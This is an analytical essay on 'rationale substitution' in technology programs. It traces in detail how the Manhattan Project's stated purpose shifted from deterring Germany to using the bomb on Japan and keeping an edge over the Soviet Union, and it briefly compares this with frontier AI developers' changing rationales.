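# When a Technology Program Outlives the Threat That Justified It: The Atomic Bomb, the Hydrogen Bomb and AI

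## What it means for a program's reason to be replaced

The United States and Britain set out to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany had no bomb, and no program large enough to make one. The work continued after its leaders had more or less satisfied themselves of this, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons either. In *The Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes a project that shifted "almost imperceptibly" from countering a German weapon to using an American one first.

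Similar questions arise about the hydrogen bomb, several later weapons and, more recently, the companies that build artificial intelligence. The reasons people later gave for these programs differ from the ones they gave at the start. This difference can have several explanations, some of them innocent.

### The bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the AI developers

The Manhattan Project was the Anglo-American program that produced the first nuclear weapons. It was named after the Manhattan Engineer District, the part of the US Army Corps of Engineers that took over the work in 1942 and built the factories for it. By Wellerstein's figures, the project cost $2 billion at the time, directly employed more than 125,000 people at its peak and involved about 500,000 overall. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* puts the cost at 0.4 percent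 of US gross domestic product in 1944.

These first bombs worked by fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. In enough uranium-235 or plutonium, this chain reaction grows until the material blows itself apart. The device the project tested in New Mexico in July 1945 exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

The hydrogen bomb draws most of its power from fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of hydrogen, and needs a fission bomb to set it off. Scientists in the 1940s called it the Super. It can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Building it took a separate decision, with its own justifications.

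Frontier AI developers build the most capable general AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Google DeepMind began in 2010 as DeepMind, an independent London company that Google later bought. Their founders spoke of making a dangerous technology safe, or of keeping it from being controlled by a single owner. Such companies now give competition with China as one reason for their work. Whether this resembles what happened to the bomb depends on what kind of change one means.

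### Substitution and its look-alikes

Rationale substitution means that a program continues for a different reason after its justifying threat has gone. The justifying threat is the danger that the program's founders said made it necessary. For example, suppose a government starts to build a long-range missile because it believes a neighbouring country is building one. The neighbour turns out to have no missile program, but the government finishes its own missile to impress an ally. Four other situations can be mistaken for rationale substitution.

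An added reason joins the original one while the original still holds. For example, the government may notice that the same rocket could launch satellites while the neighbour is still developing its missile. Large programs easily collect such reasons, which are then available to justify the program if the threat disappears.

A latent reason is one that decision-makers held from the start but stated openly only later. The cabinet wanted the prestige of a missile from its first meeting, but admitted it only when the neighbour gave up. Only the cabinet's public account has changed, so no reason has replaced another. The Manhattan Project offers a possible instance. *Always the Target*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), notes that the Japanese fleet was discussed as a target as early as May 1943, which would have astonished the project's scientists. The same account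 calls the discussion a blue-sky exercise, so it is weak evidence of a settled intention.

A pretext is a stated reason that did not motivate the people who gave it. For example, a defence minister may justify a weapons program by citing a neighbour's missile he never believed in, because he wants the factory for his home province. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes how philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In one of its examples, a chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt chancellor may introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. So a sound argument for a program is not evidence that the argument motivated anyone, and a program may have been worth having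 even if an official's reason for it was a pretext.

Pretexts and latent reasons both involve something unsaid, but they differ in whether the stated reason influenced the decision. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in 2019, when it reviewed the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*, an account of the ruling by the law firm Steptoe, quotes a passage in which the Court accepted that an agency may typically have both stated and unstated reasons. The Court objected because the only reason the government had stated, enforcement of the Voting Rights Act, seemed contrived.

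Legitimate updating means continuing for a new reason that would justify the remaining cost and risk by itself. Suppose the neighbour gives up, but another country masses troops on the border, and the missile would be worth finishing even if the neighbour had never existed. In both legitimate updating and rationale substitution, the threat goes, another reason arrives and the work continues, so dates alone can't distinguish them. The term "rationale substitution" only describes what happened to the reasons. Deciding whether the people in charge were right to go on also requires judging how good the new reason is.

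### Five questions for any case

1. What threat did the founders name at the start?
2. When did the people in charge learn that it had gone?
3. Did they decide to continue before or after they stated the new reason?
4. Would the new reason have been enough to start the program?
5. Is it enough now, counting only the cost and risk still to come?

Even the original threat can be hard to identify, because it depends on when one thinks the program began. Wellerstein distinguishes the small American research effort of 1939 to 1941, which cost about $15 million in all and studied whether a weapon was feasible, from the production program that followed, on which the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day in 1944. He thinks the belief in a race with Germany was still genuine in 1942. But he notes that officials sometimes found it useful to stress the continuity between the two efforts, since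 fear of the Nazis was easier to defend than the later motives.

People rarely learn in a single day that a threat has gone. For the German case, the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* dates the strong evidence to November 1944 and the end of the last fears to April 1945. Anyone judging a decision made between those dates has to say how much certainty was enough.

A new argument may have persuaded leaders to continue a program if they stopped to consider it before deciding, but if the work never paused and the argument came later, the program was continuing for some other reason. American administrative law limits the use of reasons supplied after a decision. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a 2017 decision to end an immigration program. The official who made the decision gave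 one ground, that the program was unlawful. Nine months later, her successor let the decision stand and added several policy reasons. The Court held that the department could explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but could not attach new reasons to the old decision. The Court said this rule is partly meant to give the public confidence that an agency's reasons are more than convenient positions for a lawsuit.

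Weapons programs are not bound by such a rule, but a fresh decision is a fair model of how an organisation can legitimately update its reasons. Somebody reopens the question, stopping is a real option, and the new reason has to outweigh the case for stopping. The legal scholar Eidelson lists after-the-fact explanations and pretextual ones as separate faults. That caution is useful outside the courts too, because people may sincerely hold a reason they thought of late.

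### Good enough to finish, too weak to start

A reason can be too weak to start a program and still strong enough to finish it, because finishing costs less. A simple rule makes the point exact. Continue if

pB > c + h

where p is the probability that the threat is real, B is the harm that the program would avert if it is, c is the cost still to come, and h is the harm to expect from the technology itself, through accident, theft or misuse. All the quantities except p are in the same units. A new reason has no p and B of its own in what follows, only a single figure for its expected benefit. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real program.

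| Situation | Expected benefit | c | h | c + h | Continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, threat as likely as not | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 20 | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Most of the money spent, threat fades | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 | No |
| A weak new reason appears | 8 | 3 | 10 | 13 | No |
| A stronger new reason appears | 15 | 3 | 10 | 13 | Yes |

The weak reason needs the most scrutiny because it fails even though its value of 8 comfortably exceeds the remaining cost of 3. Past spending has lowered c from 20 to 3 but has not changed h, so being nearly finished is a sound argument about money but not about danger. To anyone who looks only at the budget, stopping so near the end would seem perverse.

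The stronger reason, worth 15, would not have been enough to start the program, when the hurdle was 30, but it clears the remaining hurdle of 13. The answer to question four is therefore no and the answer to question five is yes, and this is legitimate updating. That nobody would have built the technology for this reason is true, but it is not a reason to stop now. The answers can also be reversed. If the builders discover that the technology is far more dangerous than they thought, and h rises to 40, then a reason worth 35 would have been enough to start the program but is not enough to continue it.

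Standard practice leaves past spending out of the calculation. Transport Scotland's *Reporting of Costs in the Financial Case* (2016), which follows the UK Treasury's appraisal guidance, counts only costs about which someone can still make a decision. Economic theory also explains why a sensible organisation may carry on even at a loss. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm whose selling price moves at random, with one cost for entering the market and another for leaving it. The price that makes entry worthwhile is well above the price at which the firm should leave. At any price between the two, a firm should keep doing what it is already doing, whether that is operating or staying out. The gap is significant even when the sunk costs are small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) applies the idea to firms that absorb operating losses for long periods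 without closing. Staying open is like holding an option, because prices may recover and a firm that has closed would have to pay to come back.

A government can reason in the same way and keep a program alive in case the threat returns. The simple rule omits this argument, which deserves some weight but better supports keeping the staff and factories together than completing the weapon. Dixit's firm also bears its own losses, and his model has no counterpart to h, which falls largely on people outside the program.

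Three of the quantities are open to dispute. One is p, which is a judgement on the evidence available at the time. In hindsight the chance of a German bomb was slight, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that American scientists, with the little intelligence they had, were right to press for the project in 1942. Philosophers argue over a similar case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Judith Thomson. You flip a light switch at home and, by a coincidence nobody could foresee, badly burn your neighbour. Many people find it hard to accept that you ought not to have flipped the switch. Ignorance is an excuse only while it lasts, so the date in question two matters a great deal.

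A very large B can outweigh almost any drop in p. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, a 2 percent chance of it gives an expected harm of 20, which is enough to keep the program going without a new reason.

The value of h also depends on how people intend to use the technology. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein's view that the goal moved from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon, and h is different for a weapon that its owners intend to use than for one they hope not to use. Strictly, h should count only the harm that continuing the program adds compared with stopping it. A developer who believes that rivals would build the same thing anyway will estimate a low h, but that belief needs as much support as the original fear did.

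### What the evidence can show about motive

The first three questions are about dates and statements, which good records can often establish. Motive is harder to determine, and the kinds of evidence about it are unreliable in different ways.

Recollections give the most direct account of why someone made a decision, but they are the least reliable evidence of its timing. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, discusses Ted Hall, who at 19 was the youngest scientist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory and passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Hall said in old age that he had acted for the sake of the balance of power, and Wellerstein remarks that this was easier to say in 1997 than in 1944. The same caution applies to more sympathetic witnesses such as the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the project and published his reasons in 1985. A memoir can still be good evidence of what choices a person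 thought they had, and it is more credible when the author admits something discreditable.

Documents from the time show what people knew and in what order they said things, but officials write memos to get something. Wellerstein observes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, found it convenient to point to gaps in the intelligence, because the mere possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything. A convenient fear can still be sincere, and a single memo will seldom show whether it was. Private papers that contradict public ones are much stronger evidence. The UNC School of Government (2016) summarises a Supreme Court case in which a prosecutor said that rejecting a juror was a last-minute decision, although the prosecution's own file had her on a list of definite noes. The Court also treated reasons that shifted over time as a sign of possible pretext. Such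 shifts need other evidence alongside them, since honest people change their reasons too.

Memoirs and memos can't show whether programs in general outlive their threats. That requires comparing cases, including programs that stopped. Comparison can show that continuing was not inevitable and suggest why some programs continued and others stopped, such as a cheap substitute or a hostile legislature. It is weak evidence of what any one person was thinking, and the choice of cases can determine the result, since fewer historians study programs that were quietly cancelled early than programs that produced a weapon.

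Psychologists, unlike historians, can vary one thing at a time. If they randomly choose which participants have already invested in a project, and only those participants then see new merits in it, the investment caused them to see those merits. Such an experiment establishes a tendency, usually in volunteers with little at stake. Whether the same tendency influenced a particular general in 1945 remains a guess, and the guess is better the more closely his situation matched the experiment.

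The record for the AI developers consists mostly of what the companies have published, such as charters, blog posts, safety policies and submissions to governments. These texts are dated and old versions often survive, so a reader can trace a change of wording almost to the day. But companies write them for investors, recruits and regulators, so a new reason may reflect only a new audience. A submission that cites China shows what the company wanted officials in Washington to read that month. Finding out whether anyone inside the company decided differently because of China requires board minutes, internal messages disclosed in lawsuits, or testimony from people who were present when decisions were made.

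## Wartime documents: from Germany to Japan to the Soviet Union

Between 1939 and 1945, scientists and officials gave three main reasons for building an atomic bomb: Germany might get one first, a bomb might win the war, and whoever had it would be stronger after the war. All three were already in writing by the summer of 1941, though they came from different people, some of whom had no power to act.

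### Reasons for starting, 1939 to 1942

The initial concern was Germany. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, describes the letter as an appeal to prevent Hitler from having a monopoly on such bombs. Alexander Sachs, the financier who discussed it with Roosevelt, recalled that the president thought the aim was to stop the Nazis from blowing up America. Sachs was not always a reliable witness, but his account fits Roosevelt's next step, setting up a small committee to study the question.

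In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wanted an atomic bomb as a deterrent. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) argued that the best reply to an enemy with such a weapon was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Malloy (2007), in *‘The Rules of Civilized Warfare’*, notes that they doubted Britain could decently use the bomb, because the wind would spread radioactive material and kill many civilians. They suggested, however, that it might serve as a depth charge near a naval base.

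The British committee that took up their idea, known as MAUD, had a different purpose. Its *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (July 1941) recommended the work because it was "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". The committee estimated that a bomb with 25 pounds of active material would equal 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant to make the material would cost about £5 million, and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It gave Germany one short paragraph, which noted German efforts to obtain heavy water, a form of water useful in some nuclear reactors.

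The committee also wrote that even if the war ended before the bombs were ready, the effort would not be wasted unless the world disarmed completely, since no nation would want to be caught without such a decisive weapon. This reason did not depend on a particular rival, so Germany's defeat could not remove it. But it is one sentence in a technical report by British scientists. It shows that the argument had been made by 1941, but not whether it influenced anyone who controlled the money.

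A draft reached Washington the same month, according to *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, read it. On 16 July he wrote to Roosevelt that a bomb would be a thousand times as powerful as existing explosives and that its use "might be determining". The letter appears in the historian Barton Bernstein's *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (1975).

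Bush wrote to Roosevelt again on 9 March 1942, in a passage quoted by IEER, that successful use of the bomb might decide the war and that it would be "an exceedingly serious matter" if the enemy got there first. Bush wanted approval for an expensive program and had good reason to use both arguments, so their order is weak evidence of which mattered more to him, but neither was an afterthought. In October 1942 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, gave Groves only one reason for producing the bomb as early as possible, which was to end the war. Groves was to save even a single day where he could.

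Germany's own decision gives a rough idea of whether the hope of a decisive weapon, without the fear of Germany, would have been enough to start the American program. Early in 1942 the German army reviewed its uranium research and asked whether a major effort would help to win the war. According to Wellerstein, the army judged a bomb technically feasible but too expensive, risky and slow, and settled for a small reactor program. Germany's situation was different in that it expected to win soon. But Bush and his deputy, James Conant, had similar doubts about cost until the British persuaded them, and the Americans hurried partly because they believed Germany might be ahead.

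### A Japanese target in 1943

The Military Policy Committee, which supervised the Manhattan Project, first discussed where to use the bomb on 5 May 1943. Bush and Conant attended, with Groves, General Wilhelm Styer and an admiral. According to Groves's summary, most of them favoured a concentration of Japanese ships at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. Styer suggested Tokyo. Others pointed out that the bomb might fail to explode, and so should be dropped where the water was too deep for easy salvage. The committee chose the Japanese as the target because the Germans would be more likely to learn something from a dud.

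In May 1943 the committee's argument for attacking Japan rather than Germany was its respect for German scientists, so the choice of target does not show that the reason for building the bomb had changed from Germany to Japan. In August the same committee warned that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war dragged on, and that the United States might then have to endure the first atomic attacks before it could "destroy the enemy".

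Still, the committee did not spell out that choosing Japan meant using the first atomic bomb on a country that had never been a competitor in building one and could not retaliate with one of its own. Houghton (2013) explains in *The Principal Uncertainty* that American intelligence made no considerable effort to look for a Japanese bomb because it assumed that Japan lacked the uranium, the industry and enough qualified physicists.

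The record contains almost no plans to use the atomic bomb on Germany. Malloy found a single mention after May 1943, a July memo in which Conant suggested retaliating if the Germans used radioactive poisons against Allied troops. The committee's August warning might count as another, though it describes no plan. Wellerstein attributes the gap to the fact that the war in Europe was clearly going to end before the bombs were ready. This explanation fits late 1944 but fits 1943 less well. In August 1943, the committee thought a bomb might be ready between the autumn of 1944 and January 1945, and the Allies had not yet landed in Normandy.

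The choice of aircraft is weaker evidence than it looks that Japan was already the target in 1943. In the second half of that year Captain William Parsons, who led the project's ordnance work, picked the B-29, a long-range bomber that the Americans never meant to fly in Europe. The official historians Hewlett and Anderson concluded that Japan must already have been the target. IEER adds that the British Lancaster could have carried the bomb to Germany, since modified Lancasters lifted bombs of 22,000 pounds. But when Groves mentioned the Lancaster as a fallback in March 1944, the head of the Army Air Forces insisted on an American plane. National pride would explain the choice of the B-29 about as well as a Japanese target does. The program to modify 46 of the aircraft and train their crews began in September 1943 and cost $76 million in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *The Costs of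 the Manhattan Project*.

Meanwhile, engineers at Los Alamos were narrowing the options. They studied an underwater bomb for use against ships and considered fitting one into a torpedo. At the end of 1943 Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, recommended postponing the underwater designs because they might spread the staff too thin. That left a bomb designed to explode high above the ground, which would badly damage houses but do little to warships or bunkers. In May 1944 Parsons told Groves that the plan was to damage the largest possible number of "dwellings and factories" beyond repair. According to Malloy, officials in Washington had not chosen cities as targets and do not seem to have noticed what these design decisions implied.

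### September 1944

By September 1944 the Allies were winning, and several people began to write about what the bomb was for. None of them yet had the evidence that would settle whether Germany was close to having one.

On 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control of it. They also agreed that the Allies "might perhaps, after mature consideration" drop it on Japan, with a warning that the attacks would go on until the Japanese surrendered. Three days later Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should drop the bomb on Japan or only threaten to. Bush replied that the question could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. American officials misfiled the Hyde Park agreement and did not see its terms until June 1945, so its cautious wording had no effect on them.

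Others wanted to use the bomb without killing anyone. On 25 September Parsons complained to Groves that people in "high and responsible quarters" were proposing a test in an American desert, since the war was going well, to show foreign observers what the United States could do to its future enemies. Parsons thought this would be a political and military failure. He wrote that an explosion in an empty place would disappoint the observers and that the test would be spectacularly expensive. Malloy reports that Oppenheimer agreed with him. Both Parsons and the people he opposed were thinking about the impression the bomb would make on countries other than Germany.

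Bush wrote to Conant, also on 25 September, that Roosevelt seemed to think he and Churchill could keep the bomb to themselves and "control the peace of the world". Both Bush and Conant feared that this would provoke the Soviet Union and make international control impossible. Five days later they briefly raised with Stimson the idea of a demonstration and a warning before any use in combat. Wellerstein writes that Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer all foresaw secret arms races after the war and hoped for international control. They came to believe that the surest way to get it was to make the first use of the bomb especially horrifying, so their wish to restrain nuclear weapons became a reason to finish one and use it.

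Roosevelt's views are hard to establish. In August 1944 he told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr that he agreed with him about approaching the Soviet Union. A few weeks later, at Hyde Park, he and Churchill decided that someone should watch Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Bernstein gives more weight to what Roosevelt signed than to what he told visitors, and concludes that Roosevelt was charming Bohr rather than confiding in him.

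### Who knew that there was no German bomb, and when

The earliest date anyone proposes is 1942. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) reports that a Norwegian at the Vemork heavy-water plant told the British that summer where its shipments were going. They went to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested research rather than a production program. The British did not pass this on to the Americans. Knowing that Germany had no production program would have mattered a great deal in 1942, when the Manhattan Project had barely begun, but the heavy-water shipments could not have established that. The MAUD Committee had already concluded that heavy water was of little immediate use for a weapon and that separating uranium-235 was the promising method. A German separation plant would not have needed deliveries from Vemork.

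The Americans learned about the German program later. Groves took control of atomic intelligence in the summer of 1943, after scientists working on their own had failed to learn anything useful. His intelligence effort included the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German scientists and their papers. In November 1944 it entered Strasbourg, where the Nazis had placed several leading scientists at the university. According to HistoryNet, the scientists refused to talk while Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientific work, went through the documents they had left behind. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time.

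Historians differ over how much this settled. Preston (2017) writes that the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered. Houghton puts the discovery in 1944 and adds that Groves's organisation convinced American leaders of it. The two accounts are compatible if people were nearly sure in November and completely sure in April. On Houghton's account, the leaders who continued the project that winter had already been told of the discovery.

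It is harder to establish when the scientists knew, because Groves allowed people to know only what their own work required. Joseph Rotblat was sure enough by December 1944 to leave. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Makhijani half a century later that he had thought Germany was the first target until the day it surrendered.

### What they had spent and what they changed

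On 23 April 1945 Groves sent Stimson a long summary of the project, which the Atomic Archive reproduces as *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). According to its accounts, the project had spent $1,493 million by 31 March 1945. Subtracting four months of spending gives an estimate for the end of November 1944. Wellerstein's average of $2.5 million a day for 1944 comes to about $76 million a month, while *Making the Atomic Bomb* gives $100 million a month for the middle of that year. At these rates, the project had spent between $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion by the end of November.

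| Date | Total spent | American knowledge of a German bomb |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1941 | About $15 million | Little, and many feared that Germany was ahead |
| End of November 1944 | $1.1 to $1.2 billion (estimate) | Strong evidence that there was none |
| 31 March 1945 | $1.49 billion | Some doubt left |
| 30 June 1945 | $1.95 billion (Groves's forecast) | Germany had surrendered |

When Goudsmit read the Strasbourg papers, the Americans had spent somewhat more than half of the eventual $2 billion. The remaining cost, at least $800 million, was too large for anyone to argue that the bomb was practically paid for, although the factories, the riskiest part of the investment, were largely built.

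According to IEER, the news from Strasbourg made no difference to the project. Makhijani now goes further and argues that the government accelerated the work in December 1944 to have bombs ready for use in the war. The evidence for this is mixed. The Hanford plant in Washington State began separating plutonium on 26 December and delivered the first of it to Los Alamos in February. But construction there had started in 1943, so output would have risen that winter without any new decision. Groves's forecast for the spring of 1945 implies spending of about $150 million a month, well above the 1944 rates. However, Wellerstein's monthly figures peak around 1944, so Groves's forecast may have been too high.

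Preparations for using the bomb became more serious from late 1944, when detailed planning began. In the spring of 1945, a Target Committee of officers and scientists met three times to recommend Japanese cities as targets. Monthly spending fell steeply only after the autumn of 1945. Groves had told Stimson in April to expect savings if the war ended early, so he at least connected the size of the program to the war with Japan.

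Even a small remaining chance of a German bomb could have justified continuing the project through the winter. That argument no longer applied after Germany surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the first test.

### Investigation, Russia and the American lead, 1945

On 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the government's war production, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that Congress would investigate nothing if the project succeeded and nothing else if it failed. Congress had been asking questions for a year. Harry Truman, one of the senators who wanted to investigate, had told Stimson in March 1944 that the War Department would bear the responsibility for any waste.

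Byrnes's memo of 3 March shows that a senior official saw failure as politically dangerous, and a cancelled project would have looked to Congress very much like a failed one. Byrnes was afraid of having no bomb to show for the money, and he suspected at the time that the whole project might be a boondoggle. A successful test would have removed that fear. The memo therefore supports a narrower claim than IEER's, which is that officials felt bound to show that the bomb had a decisive effect on the war. Byrnes later pressed for quick use in order to show results, but he did not make that argument in the memo.

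As Bernstein shows, Roosevelt's security measures were aimed at the Russians as well as the Germans from the start. In December 1942 he restricted the exchange of research with Britain, partly because he believed, wrongly, that a treaty obliged the British to share it with Moscow. In August 1943 he and Churchill agreed not to tell other countries anything about the bomb without each other's consent. Roosevelt was thinking about an advantage over the Soviet Union well before Germany dropped out of the race. But the secrecy doesn't prove that the bomb was built for use against the Soviets, and Bernstein calls the evidence of Roosevelt's postwar intentions skimpy.

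On 30 and 31 December 1944, a month after the Strasbourg discovery, Roosevelt and Stimson discussed Soviet spying on the project. Stimson said the United States should not take the Russians into its confidence until it was sure of getting something real in return, and Roosevelt thought he agreed. The two men did not decide what to ask for.

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Groves's memorandum of 23 April prepared Stimson to brief the new president, Truman, who had known almost nothing about the bomb. In it, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". "Always" is accurate for the committee discussions, which had favoured Japan from the first one in May 1943, but misleading about why the project existed. Groves's section on the project's origins does not mention Germany. Germany appears only later, under foreign activities, where he described how secrecy had hidden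 the truth about German research and concluded that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war. He also saw no prospect of a Japanese bomb. A reader who knew only this memorandum would have thought that the United States had set out to build a bomb for use against Japan.

Groves gave Truman's government two reasons to continue. The bomb should win the war sooner and save American lives, and the United States "must maintain the leadership" that it now had in atomic energy. His postwar plans did not depend on the war with Japan. They included buying up the world's uranium, improving the bomb and using heavy water to make it far more destructive, a passing reference to what became the Super.

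Stimson and Truman discussed the bomb on 25 April and set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy, with Byrnes as Truman's representative. The members assumed throughout that the United States would drop the bomb on Japan, and discussed how. Over lunch on 31 May, some of them considered a harmless demonstration but rejected it because the bomb might not work or the Japanese might move prisoners of war into the area. They later turned down the Franck Report, in which scientists in Chicago argued against a surprise attack on a city. Also on 31 May, the committee agreed that the United States should stay ahead of other countries in the field, much as Groves had advised.

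The project continued after Japan surrendered. The Army ran the factories until January 1947, when it handed production to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. By then neither of the reasons Bush had given Roosevelt in 1942 applied, since Germany was defeated and the war was won. This is a much clearer case of rationale substitution than the winter of 1944, when the United States was still fighting Japan. The new reason was to keep the American lead, which officials do not seem to have thought was in immediate danger. Houghton describes how they dismantled much of their atomic intelligence organisation after the war, assuming that the Soviet Union would need years or even decades to build a bomb. If they had continued the project because they feared a close race, they would probably have monitored Soviet progress more carefully.

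### Three ways of reading the papers

Makhijani, writing for IEER in 1995, attributes the project's continuation to momentum. Fear of Germany started the project, but by late 1944 it was too large and had taken too much from the rest of the war effort for anyone to stop it. This fits the lack of any reaction to the Strasbourg papers and the worries of Byrnes, Madigan and Parsons about an expensive project with nothing to show for it. It fits less well with the documents from before the money was spent. In 1941 Bush was recommending the bomb as a way to win the war, and in May 1943, at a meeting Makhijani himself draws attention to, the committee chose a Japanese target while the factories were still under construction. If officials already meant to bomb Japan in 1943, the news that Germany had no bomb took away less of their purpose than his explanation requires.

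Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from deterrent to first-strike weapon. This fits the papers of 1939 and 1940 well, as it does the tentative language of Hyde Park, in which two leaders seem to be getting used to an idea. It fits the MAUD report, Bush's letters and Stimson's order to Groves badly, because they present the bomb as a way to win the war, which a bomb kept only as a deterrent would not have done. Wellerstein's distinction between the early research and the production program helps his case, since the order to Groves belongs to the production program. But it also places most of the shift in 1941 and 1942, when officials still believed in the German threat, and less of it in late 1944. His description may be most accurate for the scientists, many of whom had joined to deter Hitler and did not know what the committee was discussing.

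Bernstein argues that officials had several reasons for the bomb from early on. On his account, the main purpose of using it was to end the war quickly, and impressing the Soviet Union was a secondary benefit that discouraged officials from looking for alternatives. This account fits Bush's two reasons of March 1942, Roosevelt's secrecy, and the two reasons in Groves's memorandum. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum fits less well, because it proposed the bomb almost solely as a counter-threat. Byrnes's warning of March 1945 also fits less well, because fear of a congressional investigation is not a policy aim.

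An interpretation that gives several reasons is also hard to refute, because almost any document will support one of them. The ranking of those reasons is the part that could be wrong, and the documents offer only indirect evidence about it. Byrnes told Truman in April 1945 that the bomb might let the United States "dictate our own terms at the end of the war", which could refer to Japan, the Soviet Union or both. Bernstein's best argument is hypothetical: officials would probably have reconsidered using the bomb if they had expected it to damage their country's position after the war. This is plausible, but it concerns the decision to drop the bomb. To explain the decision to keep building it in December 1944, his account has to be supplemented with part of Makhijani's. The war with Japan gave officials a real reason to continue, and the size of the project helps to explain why they never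 asked whether that reason was enough.

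## What the bomb's makers later said about why they stayed

Officials wrote most of the wartime papers. The scientists who built the bomb wrote little at the time about why they carried on, and most of their accounts date from thirty to fifty years later.

### Rotblat's account

Joseph Rotblat left Warsaw for Liverpool in April 1939 to work with the physicist James Chadwick. He had already seen that fission might make a bomb possible, and had tried to put the idea out of his mind. Germany's conquest of Poland that September changed his view. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he wanted Britain to have a bomb so that it could deter Hitler from using one by threatening to retaliate. Frisch and Peierls made the same argument a few months later.

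Rotblat went to Los Alamos with the British team in January 1944. He described his departure in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he was lodging with the Chadwicks when Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory, and thousands of Russians were dying every day for the same goal. Niels Bohr came to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West after the war.

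Rotblat was also losing his fear of Germany. He reasoned that if the Americans needed so much time and industry to make a bomb, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. The security officers had a thick file on him, according to which he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the dates in it were impossible, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

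Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. These colleagues wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat regarded all these people as a minority with a social conscience. He wrote that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

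Of these reasons, only saving lives could have justified the bomb to anyone outside the laboratory, since curiosity would not have been enough to start so expensive a project. But one physicist's resignation would hardly have delayed the bomb, so even a weak reason could be enough for a physicist to stay. Those who planned to wait for the test also left themselves only three weeks for a debate, since the test took place on 16 July 1945 and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

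Rotblat listed his colleagues' reasons for staying but not how many gave each one. He could not discuss the subject after he gave notice, so he relied on conversations from before then and from long after the war. Colleagues who mentioned saving American lives may already have been thinking about Japan in 1944, or may have adopted that reason only after Hiroshima.

### Doubts about the story

Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of Rotblat's departure were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, though no less noble. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, summarises an earlier talk in which Brown explained some of the complications. Groves had let several French scientists work on the project in Canada because the British insisted. Once the Germans had left France,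 these scientists wanted to return to Paris and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. The resulting row gave Chadwick a reason to remove everyone who was not British from his team. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Brown argues that Chadwick pushed him out.

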